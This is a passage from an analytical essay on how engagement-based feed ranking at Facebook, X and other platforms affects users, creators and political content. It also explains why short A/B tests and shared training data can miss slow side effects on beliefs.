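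This test is weaker than it seems, because recommendations also respond to users. If a clip made someone more interested in celebrities, they would watch more celebrity videos and the system would then recommend more. An advertising effect could therefore show up as a change in recommendations. The paper also doesn't test whether the two relations differ, and a p-value of 0.23 does not show that a relation is absent.

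Habit is another possible explanation. *Digital Addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2022) found that temporarily paying people to use social media less had lasting effects. According to The Hamilton Project, the study covered about 2,000 American adults, and the payments lasted three weeks. Similarly, someone who stays up late several nights in a row may keep doing so. Luo and colleagues object that habit would repeat old viewing patterns rather than change the mix of categories, but a habit of watching later at night could change that mix.

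Evidence from Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, suggests that habit isn't always strong. *Algorithm-driven Personalization and Digital Addiction* (2022) describes an experiment in which researchers paid some users to stop using the app for four weeks and others to switch off its personalization. Only the second group used the app significantly less afterwards.

### Separating retraining from users' reactions

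A platform can test retraining directly by controlling which reactions its model learns from. *PIE* (Mahajan, Qu and colleagues, 2023) describes a four-week test on Facebook Watch, Facebook's video service. For some users, about 6 per cent of the videos they saw came from an exploration system that looked for creators new to them. The engineers also trained two versions of the recommender on equal amounts of data, but included reactions to the exploratory videos in only one version's data. The table shows the change in engagement compared with users who had neither the exploratory videos nor the version trained on those reactions.

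| | Trained without the reactions | Trained with the reactions |
|---|---|---|
| No exploratory videos | Baseline | +0.28% |
| Exploratory videos | −0.53% | No significant change |

Showing people unfamiliar videos reduced engagement, and retraining the recommender on their reactions raised it. Both effects were much smaller than the 2.18 per cent rise in total use in the sleep experiment, which followed at most one boosted clip per person. The platforms and measures differ, but this is a reason to doubt that retraining caused the whole increase.

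The people in the top right cell had not seen any exploratory videos, so their gain came from other users' reactions. The same thing could have happened in the sleep experiment, because that platform also trains its recommender on data from all users. *Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing* (2025) calls the resulting error "symbiosis bias".

Luo and colleagues expect that such spillovers were limited, because only a tenth of users were in the campaign group, the boost changed very little of what they saw, and each user model depends mainly on that user's own history. Any spillover would probably have made the control group's feeds more like the campaign group's, so the researchers treat their estimates as lower bounds. That is reasonable if the shared data moved both groups in the same direction, but they did not test whether it did.

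### Discovering a taste or creating one

The experiment measured behaviour and feeds, not beliefs, so it can't show whether anyone came to think that sleep mattered less. Nobody asked users which videos they liked, either. Luo and colleagues interpret the result as the recommender discovering a taste that users already had, but they modelled each user's taste as fixed, so their model could not have represented a taste that the recommender created.

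In *Change Behavior, Motivation Will Follow(?)*, Chapman and Gneezy (2024) distinguish several ways that doing something can lead people to keep doing it. They may discover a preference, as when someone tries sushi and loves the first bite, or acquire one, as when someone learns to enjoy coffee after many cups. A habit can also form without any new preference, because repetition makes the behaviour easier.

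The recommender may have detected an interest that the user had always known about, or the user may have discovered it too. *Preference Discovery* (Delaney, Jacobson and Moenig, 2019) shows how people can miss their own tastes. In its online experiment, 646 people repeatedly chose among fictional fruits with fixed values. They began with rough guesses and learned a fruit's true value only by choosing it. Most people eventually stopped trying new fruits, and their choices became stable before they had learned all the values. Fruits that seemed unpromising at first often went untried. A user's steady viewing before the campaign is therefore weak evidence that they had no undiscovered interest in celebrities.

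Changing choices don't prove that a taste is new, either. *How do you know you won't like it if you've (never) tried* (Della Lena, Muscillo and Pin, 2026) models people with fixed tastes who encounter several things together and can't tell which they enjoyed. Someone who likes a clip may credit the celebrity, the joke or the music, then revise that opinion after the next clip. Their choices would change even though their tastes hadn't. An effect that lasts eight weeks also doesn't prove that the taste already existed, because constructed preferences can be stable too, according to *Preference construction and preference stability*.

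One boosted clip is more likely to reveal a taste than to create one, because acquired tastes usually need repeated exposure. But the campaign group then got repeated exposure, because their feeds contained slightly more games for eight weeks. The system could have detected a mild interest and then strengthened it.

To tell these explanations apart, researchers could return to both groups after eight weeks and ask them to rate the same videos. The platform could also choose half of the campaign group at random and reset their user models to what they were before the campaign. The table shows the results expected under each explanation.

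| Explanation | Campaign group's ratings of the same videos | Late-night use after the reset |
|---|---|---|
| The system detected a taste the user already knew about | Same as control group | Returns to normal |
| The user discovered or acquired a taste | Higher than control group | Stays higher, at least for a while |
| The user formed a late-night habit | Same as control group | Stays higher, at least for a while |

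Neither test would distinguish a taste users discovered from one they acquired. To tell them apart, the platform could randomly vary how many videos of an unfamiliar kind each person gets and ask for a rating after each one. A discovered taste should appear within the first few videos and then level off, while an acquired taste should grow with repetition.

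## What deployed systems and company records show

The sleep campaign reached a tenth of one platform's users, which left many others for comparison. When a company changes the feed for everyone, researchers have no comparison group and must rely on company records, public counts of likes and shares, and audits that collect what a live feed shows real users. This evidence can cover years and billions of people, including the politicians and publishers who write the posts, but it seldom includes what anyone believed.

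### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

In January 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, announced that the News Feed would encourage people to interact with friends and family and spend less time on professionally produced content. He cited research that passive viewing, especially of video, was worse for well-being than contact with other people, and he expected time on the site to fall. The company called the new goal "meaningful social interactions", or MSI.

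Most public information about the results comes from internal documents that the Wall Street Journal obtained in 2021. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, by Hagey and Horwitz, describes another motive that the company publicized less. Comments, likes and reshares had declined through 2017, people were writing fewer posts of their own, and staff feared that users might eventually leave.

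Facebook measured success with a point system. A like earned 1 point. An emoji reaction, a reshare without text or a reply to an invitation earned 5, and a significant comment, message or reshare earned 30. The company then adjusted the points according to whether the people involved were friends, strangers or members of the same group. The holiday photo and the political argument in the earlier example tied when a comment counted for five likes, but in Facebook's system a comment could count for thirty. The ranking formula may have used different weights, but engineers arranged the feed to produce as many points as possible.

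Facebook's points for a comment did not depend on whether it was friendly. In autumn 2018 Jonah Peretti, the head of the online publisher BuzzFeed, emailed Facebook about a BuzzFeed post listing things that "almost all white people" are guilty of saying. It had drawn 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many from people attacking BuzzFeed for publishing it or arguing with each other about race. If every comment counted as significant, the comments alone were worth as many points as 480,000 likes before adjustment. Peretti wrote that BuzzFeed's articles on self-care and animals had trouble reaching people.

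By the company's own measures, the change partly worked. In tests in August 2018, people spent less time on Facebook, as Zuckerberg had predicted, but comments were falling more slowly and the number of daily users had mostly improved. According to one memo, people found posts shared by close connections more meaningful, and those posts were more trustworthy. But when data scientists repeatedly surveyed users that summer, many said the quality of their feeds had declined. Internal researchers blamed the heavy weight given to reshares, among which they found misinformation, toxicity and violent content far too common.

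CJR's *Journal series reveals concerns, inaction at Facebook* (2021) concludes that the change did nothing to improve users' well-being. The published findings don't establish this, because they cover the quality of feeds and the tone of posts, and Hagey and Horwitz report no measurement of well-being before and after the change. The case for calling it a reversal rests on staff who judged that the site had become angrier. Their judgment is serious evidence about the feed, but weaker evidence about how it affected users.

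### What parties and publishers told Facebook

In April 2019 two Facebook researchers reported that a Polish political party's social media team had gone from an even split of positive and negative posts to 80 per cent negative. The team explicitly attributed the change to the new algorithm. Parties in Spain told the researchers that harsh attacks on opponents brought the most engagement. They said they tried to avoid such attacks, but "you use what works". Facebook heard similar complaints from Taiwan and India.

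Some European parties said they had changed their policy positions to get a better response on Facebook. If they did, its ranking algorithm affected even people who had never opened the site, because it changed the policies they could vote for.

These accounts have obvious weaknesses. The Polish figure is one unnamed party's estimate of its own behaviour, and a party that has turned nasty has good reason to blame somebody else. BuzzFeed had a commercial interest in complaining, since its traffic fell by 13 per cent in the first half of 2018. But Peretti's complaint was partly about his own company's output. He made the unflattering admission that his staff felt "pressure to make bad content or underperform".

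An outside count supports the same conclusion, but less strongly. Constella Intelligence, a digital risk company, found that insults and threats on Spanish public pages about politics and social issues rose by 43 per cent in the 15 months after the clashes over Catalan separatism in autumn 2017. That period began before Facebook changed its ranking, and a constitutional crisis would have made people angrier on any website.

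### The fixes and Facebook's reply

In April 2019 a Facebook data scientist proposed limiting "deep reshares", posts that reach people who neither know nor follow the original author. His colleagues later focused on "downstream MSI", a scoring term that raised a post's score if the software predicted that people further along the chain of reshares would comment on it or share it again. A post could therefore rise in one user's feed because strangers were likely to react to it later.

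In early tests on civic and health information, weakening this term reduced the spread of false content, and Facebook made the change for those subjects in spring 2020. Anna Stepanov, who led the team, then proposed extending the change. According to her memo, Zuckerberg was willing to test the idea but would not launch it if there was "a material tradeoff with MSI impact", even though MSI had contributed to the problem.

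Facebook spokesman Andy Stone denied that a ranking change was "the source of the world's divisions" and said partisan divisions in America had been growing for decades before Facebook existed. In Fox Business' *Facebook defends 2018 algorithm changes, blames 'partisan divisions' on history*, the company also said that engaging with friends and family was better for people than the alternative. Lars Backstrom, the vice-president in charge of the feed's engineering, said that people would find ways to exploit any optimization and that Facebook employed a team to limit the damage.

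Stone is right about the long-term trend, but his answer does not address the narrower finding by Facebook's researchers that the change rewarded angry posts. James Barnes, who left Facebook in 2019, said the company had hoped to bring people closer together, but the platform had become too complex for the company to understand how the change might backfire.

### A surge for local Republican parties

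In *Facebook algorithm changes may have amplified local Republican parties* (2022), the political scientists Reuning, Whitesell and Hannah looked for effects of the change from outside the company. They compared public engagement with the pages of local Republican and Democratic parties in the United States, using Facebook and Twitter records from January 2016 to August 2021.

In autumn 2018, Republican pages on Facebook began to receive many more likes, comments and shares than Democratic pages. In the first half of 2019, people shared local Republican posts 1,684,586 times, according to Miami University's *New research shows Facebook algorithm change may have helped boost visibility* (2022). That was about twice the Democratic total, even though Democrats posted more often.

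Twitter had no comparable surge, which is the best evidence that something specific to Facebook was involved. A general wave of Republican enthusiasm before the midterm elections should have appeared on both sites. But Facebook's users may have responded to the elections differently from Twitter's, and the surge came several months after Facebook announced the change. Reuning and colleagues conclude only that it "seems possible" that the ranking was responsible. Reuning added that they could not say what had caused the surge without access to the algorithm.

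Meta, Facebook's parent company, called it implausible that the 2018 algorithm change had benefited Republican groups. Engadget's *Facebook's algorithm change in 2018 benefitted Republican groups, researchers say* (2022) reports its objections that the change had reduced public content, including posts by political parties, and that the timing matched a divisive election. The first objection is weaker than it sounds, because an overall cut does not rule out a gain for pages whose posts drew unusually many comments and shares.

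We also can't tell from the counts how the Republican pages gained. Facebook may have shown their posts to more people, the same number of people may have reacted more often, or the parties may have started to write more provocative posts. The gains also don't show that anyone's opinions changed, since a committed Republican could have shared ten times as many posts while believing the same things as before.

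### How creators change everybody's feed

Clementson (2026), in *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe*, argues that ranked feeds affect what people write, which research on how feeds change readers overlooks. Ranking gives some messages more reach, people who post learn which ones spread, and the messages available to everyone gradually change. He calls engagement ranking a "selection environment", by analogy with evolution. On this view, ranking can seriously damage public information even if experiments find little short-term persuasion.

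The Polish party's estimate can illustrate how this would affect an experiment. Suppose half of a party's posts are negative, and a new ranking makes each negative post 1.5 times (an invented factor) as likely to appear as a positive one. The party later adapts by making 80 per cent of its posts negative. The table shows the negative share of the party's posts that users see.

| | Chronological feed | New ranking |
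|---|---|---|
| Before the party adapts | 50% | 60% |
| After the party adapts | 80% | 86% |

If researchers compare the two feeds after the party has adapted, they find that the negative share differs by 6 percentage points. But that share has risen by 36 points for users of the new ranking and by 30 points for users of the chronological feed, who never received the new ranking. Meta's experiment with chronological feeds began more than two and a half years after the company announced the 2018 change, so both groups' feeds already reflected whatever creators had learned by then.

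Clementson's article is a commentary, so the case for this route depends on other sources, and good data are scarce. The internal reports support the claim that creators adapt, since parties in several countries described doing so and explained why, but they don't show how much the typical creator changed. Reuning and colleagues made the right kind of comparison by following the same organizations on two platforms over several years, but they counted reactions rather than measuring the tone of the posts. Evidence that the parties' posts had turned more negative on Facebook than on Twitter after 2018 would be much stronger.

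Creators can also respond by giving up. Topix, a site known for local community forums, lost 53 per cent of its traffic in the first half of 2018, and its owners sold it the following year. More than a dozen publishing executives told the Journal that the change finally convinced them they could not rely on Facebook for readers. The supply of posts therefore depends on which publishers remain and what they have learned.

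### Angrier posts than users ask for

In an audit, researchers collect the posts a platform showed people, so they don't have to guess what those posts were. In February 2023, Smitha Milli and colleagues recruited 806 American Twitter users for the audit in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*. A browser extension saved the first ten tweets that the engagement-based algorithm chose for each person. The researchers also collected the ten newest tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then answered questions about all of these tweets in random order, without being told which feed each came from.

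The table gives the difference between the algorithm's choices and the chronological ones, in standard deviations. All of the differences are statistically significant.

| Outcome | Effect of the algorithm |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed in the tweets | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed in political tweets | +0.75 |
| Partisanship of political tweets | +0.24 |
| Hostility towards the other side in political tweets | +0.24 |
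| Reader's feelings about the other side after reading | −0.17 |
| Reader's feelings about their own side after reading | +0.08 |
| Reader wants to see such tweets, all subjects | +0.06 |
| Reader wants to see such tweets, politics only | −0.18 |

Overall, users slightly preferred the algorithm's selection, but for political posts they preferred the chronological one. Twitter's own tests had found that the algorithm made people spend more time on the site, so users' stated preferences conflicted with their behavior most clearly for political posts.

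Participants reported their feelings towards the other side immediately after each tweet, so the fall of 0.17 SD is a momentary reaction, which Milli and colleagues say may not last. It is not comparable with the shift in political views that Gauthier and colleagues measured after weeks on X's algorithmic feed.

The researchers also rebuilt each feed from the same twenty or so tweets, choosing the ten that the user most wanted to see. These feeds were less angry and less partisan than the algorithm's, but nearly all the improvement came from removing tweets by the other side and attacks on the user's own side. Attacks on the other side remained about as common as in the algorithm's feeds, and users' feelings about the two sides did not differ significantly between the feeds. A company that followed users' stated wishes could therefore make their feeds more pleasant but also more one-sided.

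That side effect may be avoidable. In another version, when a user wanted several tweets equally, the researchers ranked the less hostile ones first. Hostile content fell sharply, and users did not see more tweets from their own side. But the researchers had only twenty tweets to choose from, half of them selected for engagement, while a platform could search millions of posts for civil ones from the other side.

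Participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in general, and each saw a snapshot of the feed. The algorithm had also influenced the chronological tweets used as a baseline. Users had found some of the accounts they followed through it, and the people who wrote them may have learned to tailor their tweets to it. Milli and colleagues point out that, if so, the algorithm's long-term effect on content could be larger than the audit measured.

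### When an argument counts as interest

Suppose a woman who cares about the environment writes a furious reply to a post mocking a climate protest. The recommender raises its estimate of how likely she is to reply to such posts. Because replies count heavily in the ranking, similar posts rank higher and she soon sees more of them. Her preferences have not changed, but the user model is now a worse guide to what she wants, even though it predicts her replies better.

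*Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) looked for this pattern among 715 American users of X in September and October 2024. Participants completed a survey on the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's 19 basic values, such as caring, tradition and security. The researchers then used a language model trained on human judgements to identify which values each post expressed. They took posts by accounts that participants followed and compared those the algorithm promoted into the "For you" feed with those it left out.

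The algorithm favoured posts about obeying rules, the security of society and tradition. It held back posts about caring, dependability and the protection of nature. The researchers compared this with people's own priorities using a rank correlation, which is 1 if two lists are in the same order, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and around 0 if they are unrelated. For example, the algorithm ranked four of the values in the order security, tradition, nature, caring. For someone who ranks them caring, tradition, nature, security, the correlation would be −0.8.

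| Compared with users' own values | All | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posts by accounts they follow | 0.30 | no difference between the parties | no difference between the parties |
| Posts the algorithm promotes | −0.15 | −0.23 | −0.04 |
| Posts they like | – | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Posts they repost | – | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| Posts they reply to | – | −0.07 | 0.06 |

The accounts people follow and the posts they like and repost roughly match their values. The posts they reply to hardly match at all, and for Democrats the relation is slightly negative. In a second study with the same design, the correlation for promoted posts was −0.20 for Democrats and +0.04 for Republicans, so the mismatch appeared again only for Democrats.

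Replies made up only 6.8 per cent of engagement, but X's published code from 2023 gave a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. If the other 93 per cent had all been likes, replies would have carried about two thirds of the total weight. Under the weights reported for August 2026, when a reply counted for ten likes, their share would be about 42 per cent. These estimates are rough because the formula uses predictions rather than past replies, but they show how a rare reaction can dominate a ranking.

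404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026) quotes Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, as confirming that the reply prediction had been the largest source of ragebait, meaning posts designed to provoke anger, and that the company knew angry replies were bringing people more of it. In July 2026 X multiplied that prediction by 15 for posts by friends. Bier said this cut ragebait by an order of magnitude, but he did not explain how X had measured it. The change was probably the boost for mutuals that he had called "a small tweak".

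The study supports a narrower conclusion than 404 Media's summary, which said that the algorithm learns what users hate. The researchers seem to have pooled everyone's feeds to estimate a single pattern of which posts X promotes, then compared each person's values with that pattern. A negative correlation could therefore mean that X promotes the same kinds of posts to everyone and that Democrats happen to like them less. Stanford University's *How 'For You' feeds amplify outrage* (2026) also says that the feed quickly drifts away from a user's values, but a comparison at one point in time cannot establish that.

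There is also little evidence on replies. The usable records contain 961 reactions from 149 people, so if 6.8 per cent of the reactions were replies, there were about 65. Epstein and colleagues say the mechanism still needs a causal test with more data. Epstein told 404 Media that Democrats may have met more right-wing content on X, or may be more willing to argue with posts they dislike, and that he did not want to speculate further. Bier's account makes the angry-reply loop more credible but does not show how much of the gap between the parties the loop explains.

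Some of the same researchers have built a browser extension that ranks posts by values the user chooses. In two experiments with 141 and 250 people, *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) found that users could create feeds that matched their values and differed substantially from the engagement-based ones. Epstein worries that such feeds could become "value echo chambers". The worry seems reasonable, because Milli's reconstructed feeds had fewer posts from the other side.

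### The feeds people say they prefer

In YouGov's summer 2026 poll, *Frequent social media users are more likely to prefer the algorithm*, 46 per cent of Americans said they preferred a chronological feed and 26 per cent an algorithmic one. Among the heaviest users, 44 per cent preferred an algorithmic feed and 38 per cent a chronological one.

In an older YouGov survey, *Social Media Preferences*, respondents rated each approach separately. Of these, 76 per cent called chronological order a good idea and 48 per cent said the same of algorithmic ranking. Many people evidently find both acceptable, which a survey can't show if it makes them choose one. Because the questions differ, comparing the two surveys can't show whether opinion has shifted.

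Sky TG24's *Feed social* (2026) suggests that the most frequent users adapt to the algorithm and even learn to appreciate it. In that case, using a recommender would have made people like recommenders more. But the poll is equally consistent with people who already like algorithmic feeds spending more time on them. Age may also explain some of the gap between frequent and less frequent users, since Sky TG24 reports that it is strongly related to the preference for chronological order, and younger people tend to use social media more. Only repeated interviews with the same people, starting before they became heavy users, could separate these explanations.

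Americans prefer chronological feeds to algorithmic ones by a wide margin when a pollster describes the two, but Milli's participants slightly preferred the algorithm's selection when they judged actual tweets. People may dislike the idea of algorithmic ranking more than they dislike its results. A platform that asked only one of these questions could misjudge what its users want.

### When Facebook held politics back

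Facebook has reduced political material several times, and the clearest records are of what then appeared in people's feeds. Bagchi and colleagues found that untrustworthy sources received a smaller share of views when Facebook introduced emergency measures around the 2020 election. The company also restricted political advertising that autumn, then lifted the restriction in Georgia a few weeks before the state's two Senate elections in January 2021. Journalists at The Markup examined what Georgians saw, and partisan material had returned, according to Nieman Lab's *In Georgia, Facebook’s changes brought back a partisan News Feed*.

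The change in the feed is hardly surprising, since campaigns in two decisive races could buy advertisements again. The company had also lifted an advertising rule, which is different from changing a ranking weight. The episode does show how quickly a feed can change when a company removes a safeguard, but it provides no evidence that Georgians' opinions changed as a result.

Later in 2021 Facebook expanded tests of a ranking change that put less emphasis on how likely people were to comment on or share political posts. Backstrom said that for sensitive subjects such as politics, the drawbacks of relying on engagement outweighed the benefits. The change was close to what the integrity team had proposed well over a year earlier. User surveys and criticism of Facebook's role before the January attack on the Capitol had encouraged the company to reduce political content.

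One recent experiment gives little reason to expect such cuts to change beliefs in the short term. AdNews' *STUDY* (2026) reports that researchers removed about 70 per cent of the content from untrustworthy sources from the feeds of more than 15,000 Facebook and Instagram users for three months and found no measurable effect on false beliefs or polarization. However, the publishers of that content still had the rest of their audience, so they had little reason to change what they wrote.

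### From records to beliefs

Researchers can study beliefs as well as behavior by interviewing the same people repeatedly and tracking what they do online. Garrett (2026), in *The limited effects of social media use on misperceptions*, did this with two large groups of Americans, one during the 2020 election and the other during the Covid-19 pandemic. He compared people with one another and also compared each person's periods of heavier and lighter use. The second comparison removes stable differences between people, such as education, which might lead someone both to use Facebook less and to reject false claims. Use of Facebook, Twitter, YouTube or Instagram was not associated with a significant decline in people's ability to tell true claims from false ones.

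This is evidence against a large direct effect of using these sites on that ability. It does not test the effect of a change to the ranking, because someone who spends an extra hour on Facebook sees more of everything, including friends' photos and reliable news, while the ranking may stay the same. Use can also coincide with other causes, since a person may scroll more during a crisis, when false rumours are circulating everywhere. And if Facebook's ranking leads parties to write nastier messages and newspapers report them, light users see those messages too, so comparing light and heavy users would understate the total effect.

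Nobody has published a record that connects Facebook's 2018 ranking change to users' beliefs or preferences. The company's documents describe a plausible way that a point system led to angrier posts. To test whether the change also affected beliefs, Facebook could have introduced the new ranking at different times in randomly chosen countries and surveyed the same people in each country before and after. Politicians in each country would have faced a single ranking and had time to adapt to it, so the comparison would have included their response.

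Facebook could vary the feed by country. By April 2020 it was already changing the downstream term in a few countries, including Ethiopia and Myanmar. It did not choose those countries at random. Both had serious ethnic violence, so a comparison with calmer countries would have picked up the effects of the conflicts as well as those of the ranking.

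## Why fast models and short tests miss side effects

Facebook's researchers connected angrier posts with the 2018 ranking change only after the company had launched it. A company could notice a side effect earlier if its ranking software predicted it or a test on a small share of users revealed it. But the software has about a second to order a feed, and many tests end within weeks.

### A second and a half per feed

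In 2023 Twitter, now X, reported that its software took under 1.5 seconds on average to pick about 1,500 posts from hundreds of millions, score them and assemble a feed. It did this about 5 billion times a day. Each run used 220 seconds of processor time, spread across many processors working at once. Taken at face value, these figures mean that building feeds kept nearly 13 million processor cores busy around the clock, so even a small extra calculation per post would have added up to a lot of processor time.

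Planning a sequence of posts takes far more computation than choosing one post at a time. To choose the best single post from 1,500 candidates, a ranker computes 1,500 scores. To choose the best sequence of two posts, allowing for the first to change how the user reacts to the second, it would have to compare about 2.2 million sequences if it checked them all, and about 3.4 billion for three posts. More efficient methods can avoid checking every sequence, but they still need a model of how users change.

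### What the shortcuts hide

The first shortcut is a filter that needs little computation. Twitter chose among posts from followed accounts using logistic regression, a simple formula that adds up weighted facts and converts the total into a probability. Its engineers admitted in 2023 that they had last trained this model several years earlier. *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (2026), which reconstructs the 2023 system, describes how a filter of this type narrowed the pool before a neural network did the final scoring. X's current software filters strangers' posts by comparing embeddings instead.

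A filter can narrow the feed without anyone noticing. Suppose a user would enjoy chess videos, but an outdated filter drops them all. The larger model never scores them and the user never reacts to them, so the next round of training data contains no sign of the mistake. Adding a variety bonus to the final ranking wouldn't fix it, because the bonus can only rearrange the posts that got past the filter.

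The user model also leaves out information about users. Twitter's 2023 system described people partly by which of 145,000 communities they belonged to, which it updated every three weeks. X now looks up embeddings with hash functions, which let a table serve more users and posts than it has rows, although unrelated users or posts may share an entry. These descriptions only need to predict reactions, so if a woman begins to doubt vaccines but watches as many videos about them as before and reacts in the same way, her user model may stay the same.

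X's model also scores each post without considering the other candidates. This keeps a post's score the same whatever appears around it, so the software can store and reuse it. But posts can have a combined effect that none of them has alone. Ten burglary videos in an evening may convince a viewer that burglaries are rising, even if a single video would not affect what they believe about crime.

X makes some corrections after scoring posts. *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian report on the code X released in August, describes a penalty that halves the score with each further post by the same author, to a minimum of a quarter of its original value. Another step separates similar posts. The author penalty would not apply to ten burglary videos by ten different people, and the other step could spread them through the feed without removing any.

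The software also predicts only a limited set of reactions. The 2023 network predicted ten, and the May 2026 documentation lists fifteen. By December, Mick counted 31 scores in the code. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Changes X Algorithm Again To Focus on Read Time* (2026) reports that X is developing models that better predict viewing time and whether people finish reading. These models would still predict behaviour in the app. *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* (2026) argues that recommenders favour fast, reactive signals over reflective judgement, so they can fail to detect users' regret.

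Negative reactions only partly fill this gap. In the August code, a report has 468 times the weight of a like. But according to Antipov, X said that people are on average more than a thousand times less likely to report a post than to like it. Reports therefore subtract less than half as much from the average score as likes add. A person who has come to believe a false claim also has no reason to report it.

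Finally, the score doesn't include a forecast of how the user will change. In the earlier example of gradual drift, X's formula would give any one of the 50 items the same score whether or not that item shifted the user's opinion, as long as the predicted reactions were the same.

The time limit doesn't fully explain this omission, because a company could run a slow forecast overnight and use it to choose the weights. The company would still lack data on beliefs, which faster computers would not supply. In his essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan writes that there is no good way to measure how one ranking decision contributes to a long-term goal, whereas every post in a feed produces immediate feedback about engagement.

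### A drift too slow for a two-week test

An A/B test that tracks only engagement can miss a change in belief however long it runs. Survey questions would help, but only if the test were large or long enough to detect the change.

Suppose a tweak to the algorithm shifts users' average attitude by 0.01 standard deviations (SD) a week. After two weeks, when the shift is 0.02 SD, the company surveys 5,000 users with the tweak and 5,000 without it. The standard error of the difference, which measures how much it typically varies by chance, is √(2/5,000) = 0.02 SD. Even if the survey found exactly the true shift, the 95 per cent confidence interval would run from about −0.02 to 0.06 SD, so the company couldn't tell the shift from chance. About five out of six tests like this would find no significant difference.

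The company would need about 39,000 people in each group (2 × 2.8² ÷ 0.02²) to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a shift of 0.02 SD. The 2.8 is the sum of 1.96, for the usual 5 per cent significance level, and 0.84, for 80 per cent power.

The company could also run the test for four more weeks, which would be as useful as surveying 68,000 more people. With 5,000 people per group, it has an 80 per cent chance of detecting a shift of 2.8 × 0.02 = 0.056 SD, and this drift reaches that size during the sixth week.

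If the drift continued at the same rate, it would reach 0.52 SD in a year. This is a strong assumption, because 0.52 SD is more than four times the shift that Gauthier and colleagues measured after switching on X's algorithm for an average of seven weeks. The drift could instead level off or stop. The table shows three possibilities that look the same after two weeks.

| Course of the drift | 2 weeks | 6 weeks | 26 weeks | 52 weeks |
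|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continues at 0.01 SD a week | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.26 | 0.52 |
| Weakens by a tenth each week | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Stops after two weeks | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

Even with 39,000 people per group, the company couldn't tell from the test which row it was in. It would have to measure the same groups again later.

### Groups that share posts and creators

Even longer tests with more users can still miss some side effects, because the test group and the comparison group use the same platform. If creators adapt to the algorithm change being tested, their new posts reach the comparison group too.

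Users also pass posts on to one another. In a simulation for his essay, Narayanan made users less likely to notice a post in their feeds. A 10 per cent reduction hardly affected the post's reach, but a 20 per cent reduction cut it tenfold because too few people saw the post to keep passing it on. He cautions that the exact numbers are unimportant, but the simulation shows that a small demotion can have an abrupt effect.

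A test on 1 per cent of users would probably miss such a drop, because the other 99 per cent would keep sharing the post as before. Users in the test would see it only about 20 per cent less often, and it would stop spreading only after a full launch. If an engineer used the demotion against spam, harmless posts that the spam filter flagged by mistake could disappear from most feeds, even though the test had indicated a modest loss.

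### When both groups train the same model

The recommender usually also learns from both groups' reactions, which causes the symbiosis bias that may have affected the sleep experiment. In *Reducing Symbiosis Bias Through Better A/B Tests of Recommendation Algorithms*, Brennan, Lin and colleagues (2023), from Google and the University of California, Berkeley, separate an algorithm's direct effect on its users from what it gains by learning from other people's data.

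In an invented example, a tweak has the side effect of directly raising the share of angry posts by 1 percentage point. Training the model entirely on data from people with the tweak adds another 4 points, so a full launch would raise the share by 5 points. The table applies the team's formula to tests in which half the users get the tweak.

| Test | Rise with the tweak | Rise without it | Measured effect |
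|---|---|---|---|
| One model trained on everyone's data | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Each group trains its own model | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Tweak assigned by country, a quarter of learning from abroad | 4.5 | 0.5 | 4 |
| Full launch compared with no launch | 5 | 0 | 5 |

In the ordinary test, half the training data comes from people with the tweak, so both groups' feeds rise by 2 points through training. Comparing the groups cancels out this shared rise and leaves only the direct effect, a fifth of the true total. If each group has its own model, the comparison group is unaffected, but the tweak's model learns from only half as many people as it would after launch.

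To see how large the bias could become, Brennan and colleagues simulated 100 users and 1,000 items over 100 rounds. Ten new items appeared in each round, so the recommenders always had more to learn. After ten rounds of random recommendations, they divided the users between pairs of algorithms. One algorithm recommended what each user would enjoy most, another chose at random, and two relied on tastes inferred from past choices.

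The researchers compared the rate at which users accepted recommendations in each test with the rate when everyone had the same algorithm. In the worst cases, the ordinary test exaggerated an algorithm's acceptance rate nearly tenfold. This often happened because one algorithm learned from the other's exploration without exposing its own users to unappealing items. The error tended to shrink when more users had the algorithm being measured. But the community had only 100 users, and few companies would test a random recommender, so a tenfold error is probably not typical.

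The team also found signs of the bias on a real platform with millions of users. In a 25 per cent test assigned by country, the company boosted recently published content. Among the unboosted countries, engagement with recent content was higher where users had previously engaged with much the same items as users in boosted countries. This is consistent with the shared model learning which new items people liked from reactions in the boosted countries. Among the boosted countries, overlap with other boosted countries made almost no difference. The researchers acknowledge that this before-and-after comparison isn't fully rigorous. It also measured engagement, so it doesn't show how large the bias would be in a test of beliefs.

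### Separate data and whole-region tests

Separating the training data removes one source of error but creates another, because each model learns from fewer people and may recommend less well. This loss can be greater for one algorithm than for the other. The model with the tweak is especially disadvantaged if only a few users get it. A company can reduce this problem by comparing two groups of equal size and leaving everyone else out of the analysis.

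A stricter test splits both the users and the posts, so each group sees only its own half of the posts. This reduced the bias most in the main simulation. But a smaller supply of posts can make recommendations worse, and on a social network the split would hide many friends' posts.

Whole-region tests keep most friends, creators and training data together, so they can capture side effects that a test on scattered users would miss, such as politicians writing angrier posts. In the simulation, assigning clusters of similar users reduced the bias least of the three designs, but it did not add error from using less data.

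The main drawback is lower precision. Suppose a company assigns 20 countries to each ranking and surveys 250 people per country, again 5,000 per group. If 1 per cent of the variation in attitudes is between countries, the standard error rises from 0.02 to about 0.037 SD. Surveying every user would reduce it only to about 0.032 SD, because elections, scandals and other local events would still make countries differ. Even then, the smallest shift the company could reliably detect would be about 0.09 SD, which the invented drift would take nine weeks to reach.

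Another design, called a switchback, alternates everyone between the old and new rankings. Everyone sees the same ranking at any given moment, so there is no second group to affect the result, but effects from one period can carry over into the next. Switchbacks are therefore poorly suited to measuring lasting side effects, such as newly followed accounts. Brennan and colleagues add that companies dislike how much traffic the design takes up at once.

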